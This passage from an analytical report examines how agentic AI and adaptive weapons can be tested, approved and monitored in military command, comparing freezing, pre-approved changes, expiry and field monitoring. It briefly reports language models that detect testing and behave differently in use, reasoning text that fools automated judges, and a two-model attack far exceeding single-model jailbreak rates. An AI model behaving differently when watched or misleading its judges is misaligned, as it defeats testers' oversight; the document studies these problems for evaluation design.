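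In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine whether existing methods could support a promise like that. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, all of which AI agents weaken.

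| What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It makes up new combinations of actions |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | It decides which sources to consult |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | It may gain tools and databases after approval |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | An early difference affects every later step |
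| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free-form text that no specification covers |
| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | It may act faster, and on more things at once, than one person can follow |

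The first row is easy to underestimate. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and a unit that is protecting the main attack. Moving the second would leave the attack exposed an hour before it began. A tester who sorted behaviour into classes could put both moves under "reassign a unit" and sample only the harmless one.

The row on declared changes matters most for re-testing. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval force. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its sensor observations and its own inferences without marking which is which. Those inferences affect what the agent does next, and they did not exist when testers examined it. The software is unchanged, so nothing prompts anyone to test the agent again. Regression testing doesn't help, because test teams normally begin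 it when a developer announces a new release.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point is inferring behaviour in the field from test results, rather than the results themselves. Even if an agent passes every required test, a commander may have little reason to expect it to behave the same way three months later. Some language models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

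The paper does not conclude that testing agents is pointless. It finds that several narrower claims remain supportable if the methods behind them mature:

- The agent is trustworthy for one defined role, such as proposing supply routes in one sector, under stated conditions.
- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- A separate program checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take effect, much as the munition's boundary monitor does.
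- Testers have measured how much the agent's behaviour varies when they repeat the same task from the same starting memory.

Measuring how much an agent's behaviour normally varies between runs makes later monitoring possible. An agent that takes the expected step 99 times in 100 will follow the expected path through 50 steps only about 60 per cent of the time, so a difference between two runs means little by itself. Once testers know the normal variation, they can recognise a change that exceeds it. For example, they can keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, regularly give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in use. A growing difference would show that the stored memory had changed the agent's behaviour, but not whether the change was for the worse.

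Checking every step by hand is laborious, so another language model can be used to judge them. Richard and colleagues consider these automated judges better suited to exploration and to sorting cases for human attention than to certification. They cite a benchmark in which no judge did well on every type of task, and an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

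Testing agents individually can also miss risks that arise when they are combined. In one experiment, an attacker using two models together obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The researchers therefore recommend reopening the approval of a whole team of agents whenever its membership or structure changes.

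The paper has substantial limits. The researchers ran no experiments and inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods. The paper covers only the public record, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers chose their dozen interviewees through personal contacts, and many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints and remain untried in military command. They also do not assess whether operators can supervise such agents, although human oversight is half of what armed forces promise.

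These limits affect some of the conclusions more than others. Unrecorded memory can change behaviour without changing the version number, and no experiment is needed to see this. The paper can't establish how often that happens or how serious it is, because that would take experiments. It also excludes rule-based systems and ordinary machine learning, so most of its argument doesn't apply to the example munition, though it would apply to an agent that chose the munition's search area.

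### Four policies for an enemy who adapts within weeks

An authority can freeze a weapon's software, approve a range of changes in advance, let approvals expire, or monitor the weapon in service and withdraw it if problems appear. To compare the drawbacks of these options, suppose the enemy introduces a new camouflage net every eight weeks, and each net cuts the share of radars the example munition finds from 80 to 40 per cent until developers retrain the recogniser.

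Freezing the software makes verification easiest, because every test of the program still applies to the version in use and the operator has only one checksum to know. But the munition finds 40 per cent of radars or fewer from the first new net onwards. Units then have to launch at least twice as many munitions for the same result, which creates more opportunities for wrong attacks. In a keynote published by SERC (2024), an American systems engineering research centre, the Pentagon's operational test office argued that the side that can fix and improve its software most rapidly and reliably will have the advantage in future conflicts. According to CSIS, Russia is already learning from every engagement of its V2U drone.

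Ordinary re-approval may also be too slow. If it takes twelve weeks and the enemy changes nets every eight, each retrained version arrives four weeks after the enemy has switched to another net. Even the 30 days the Pentagon allows for deploying new general-purpose models would take up more than half of each eight-week cycle.

Approving a range of changes in advance is faster, and American regulators already do it for medical devices. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make to an AI-enabled device, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what their effects will be. The agency reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The guidance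 also sets out which changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A plan for the munition might permit retraining on pictures of new nets and decoys for the radar models already approved. Each version would have to pass the tests for every protected category, including tests on scenes the developer had never seen. A new type of target, a new kind of terrain or a change to the attack rule would need a full review. If retraining and testing under the plan took two weeks, the munition would work at 40 per cent for two weeks in every eight and at 80 per cent for the other six, an average of 70 per cent.

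The plan's main weakness is that it covers only the kinds of change that somebody foresaw. If the enemy starts parking radars inside barns, retraining on nets won't help, and the update has to go through the slow procedure just when speed matters most. Small permitted losses can also add up. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last at recognising buses, ten updates can lower accuracy by ten points. The rule should therefore require testers to compare every version with the one that the authority originally approved.

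Medical devices are also an easier case because no enemy is trying to deceive them, whereas an enemy can arrange the scenes from which weapon developers collect new training pictures. Senator Gallego raised a related danger in a letter about the Directive's 90-day update. After a friendly-fire incident, the United States could lose its access to bases or airspace in the country concerned, so an adversary has reason to provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. The FDA is also independent of the companies it regulates, while a military service would probably run most of the tests on its own weapon.

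An expiry date guards against a weapon staying in use through neglect, because approval lapses unless somebody renews it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the right period is hard to choose. During the three years that the Coons-Reed bill would allow, this enemy would change its nets about 19 times. An eight-week limit would keep up with these changes, but if each renewal required 299 live flights, renewals would cost almost $200 million a year. Approval could also expire during a battle, leaving units with munitions they are no longer allowed to use, and their commanders would ask for waivers. Ending or suspending approval after specific events, such as the first confirmed sighting of a new decoy, would be more sensible. Richard and colleagues similarly recommend defined expiry conditions, with a named owner for whatever uncertainty remains.

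Monitoring after fielding detects missed radars much faster than a rise in wrong attacks. If crews learn what each munition hit, ten launches are enough to reveal a problem with a new net, because a munition that still found 80 per cent of radars would find four or fewer in ten attempts less than 1 per cent of the time. Wrong attacks are far rarer. If a new decoy or a bad update raised their rate from 1 in 1,000 launches to 1 in 100, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the next 100 launches. The munition would probably have attacked something it shouldn't have before anyone had grounds to withdraw it. Armed forces that relied on monitoring alone would therefore be slow to discover that a weapon had become more dangerous to civilians.

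Withdrawing a version means that crewed aircraft must attack the radars while engineers look for the fault. The operator's tablet could refuse to launch a withdrawn version, but a unit cut off by jamming might not receive the notice for days, and an enemy who learned to forge the notice could disable every munition at once. Narrowing the approval would often be enough, for example by forbidding launches near towns until testers have examined the new decoy.

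For the example munition, a mixture is probably best. The authority could freeze the boundary monitor, the abort and the attack rule, which limit the harm and don't depend on whether targets are under nets. It could approve retraining of the camera recogniser in advance, and use monitoring to decide when to retrain it or suspend use of the munition. This requires a standing team with recent pictures, protected test scenes and range time booked ahead, and a contract that keeps the developer responsible after fielding.

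Two-week approvals also depend on testers who are ready to start on the first day. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster but argues for modernising testing and oversight instead of eliminating them. He warns that gutting the Pentagon's capacity to test could discourage troops from using the systems at all. A crew that has watched one update make the munition worse has good reason to keep the old version on its tablets, even if the new one has been certified.
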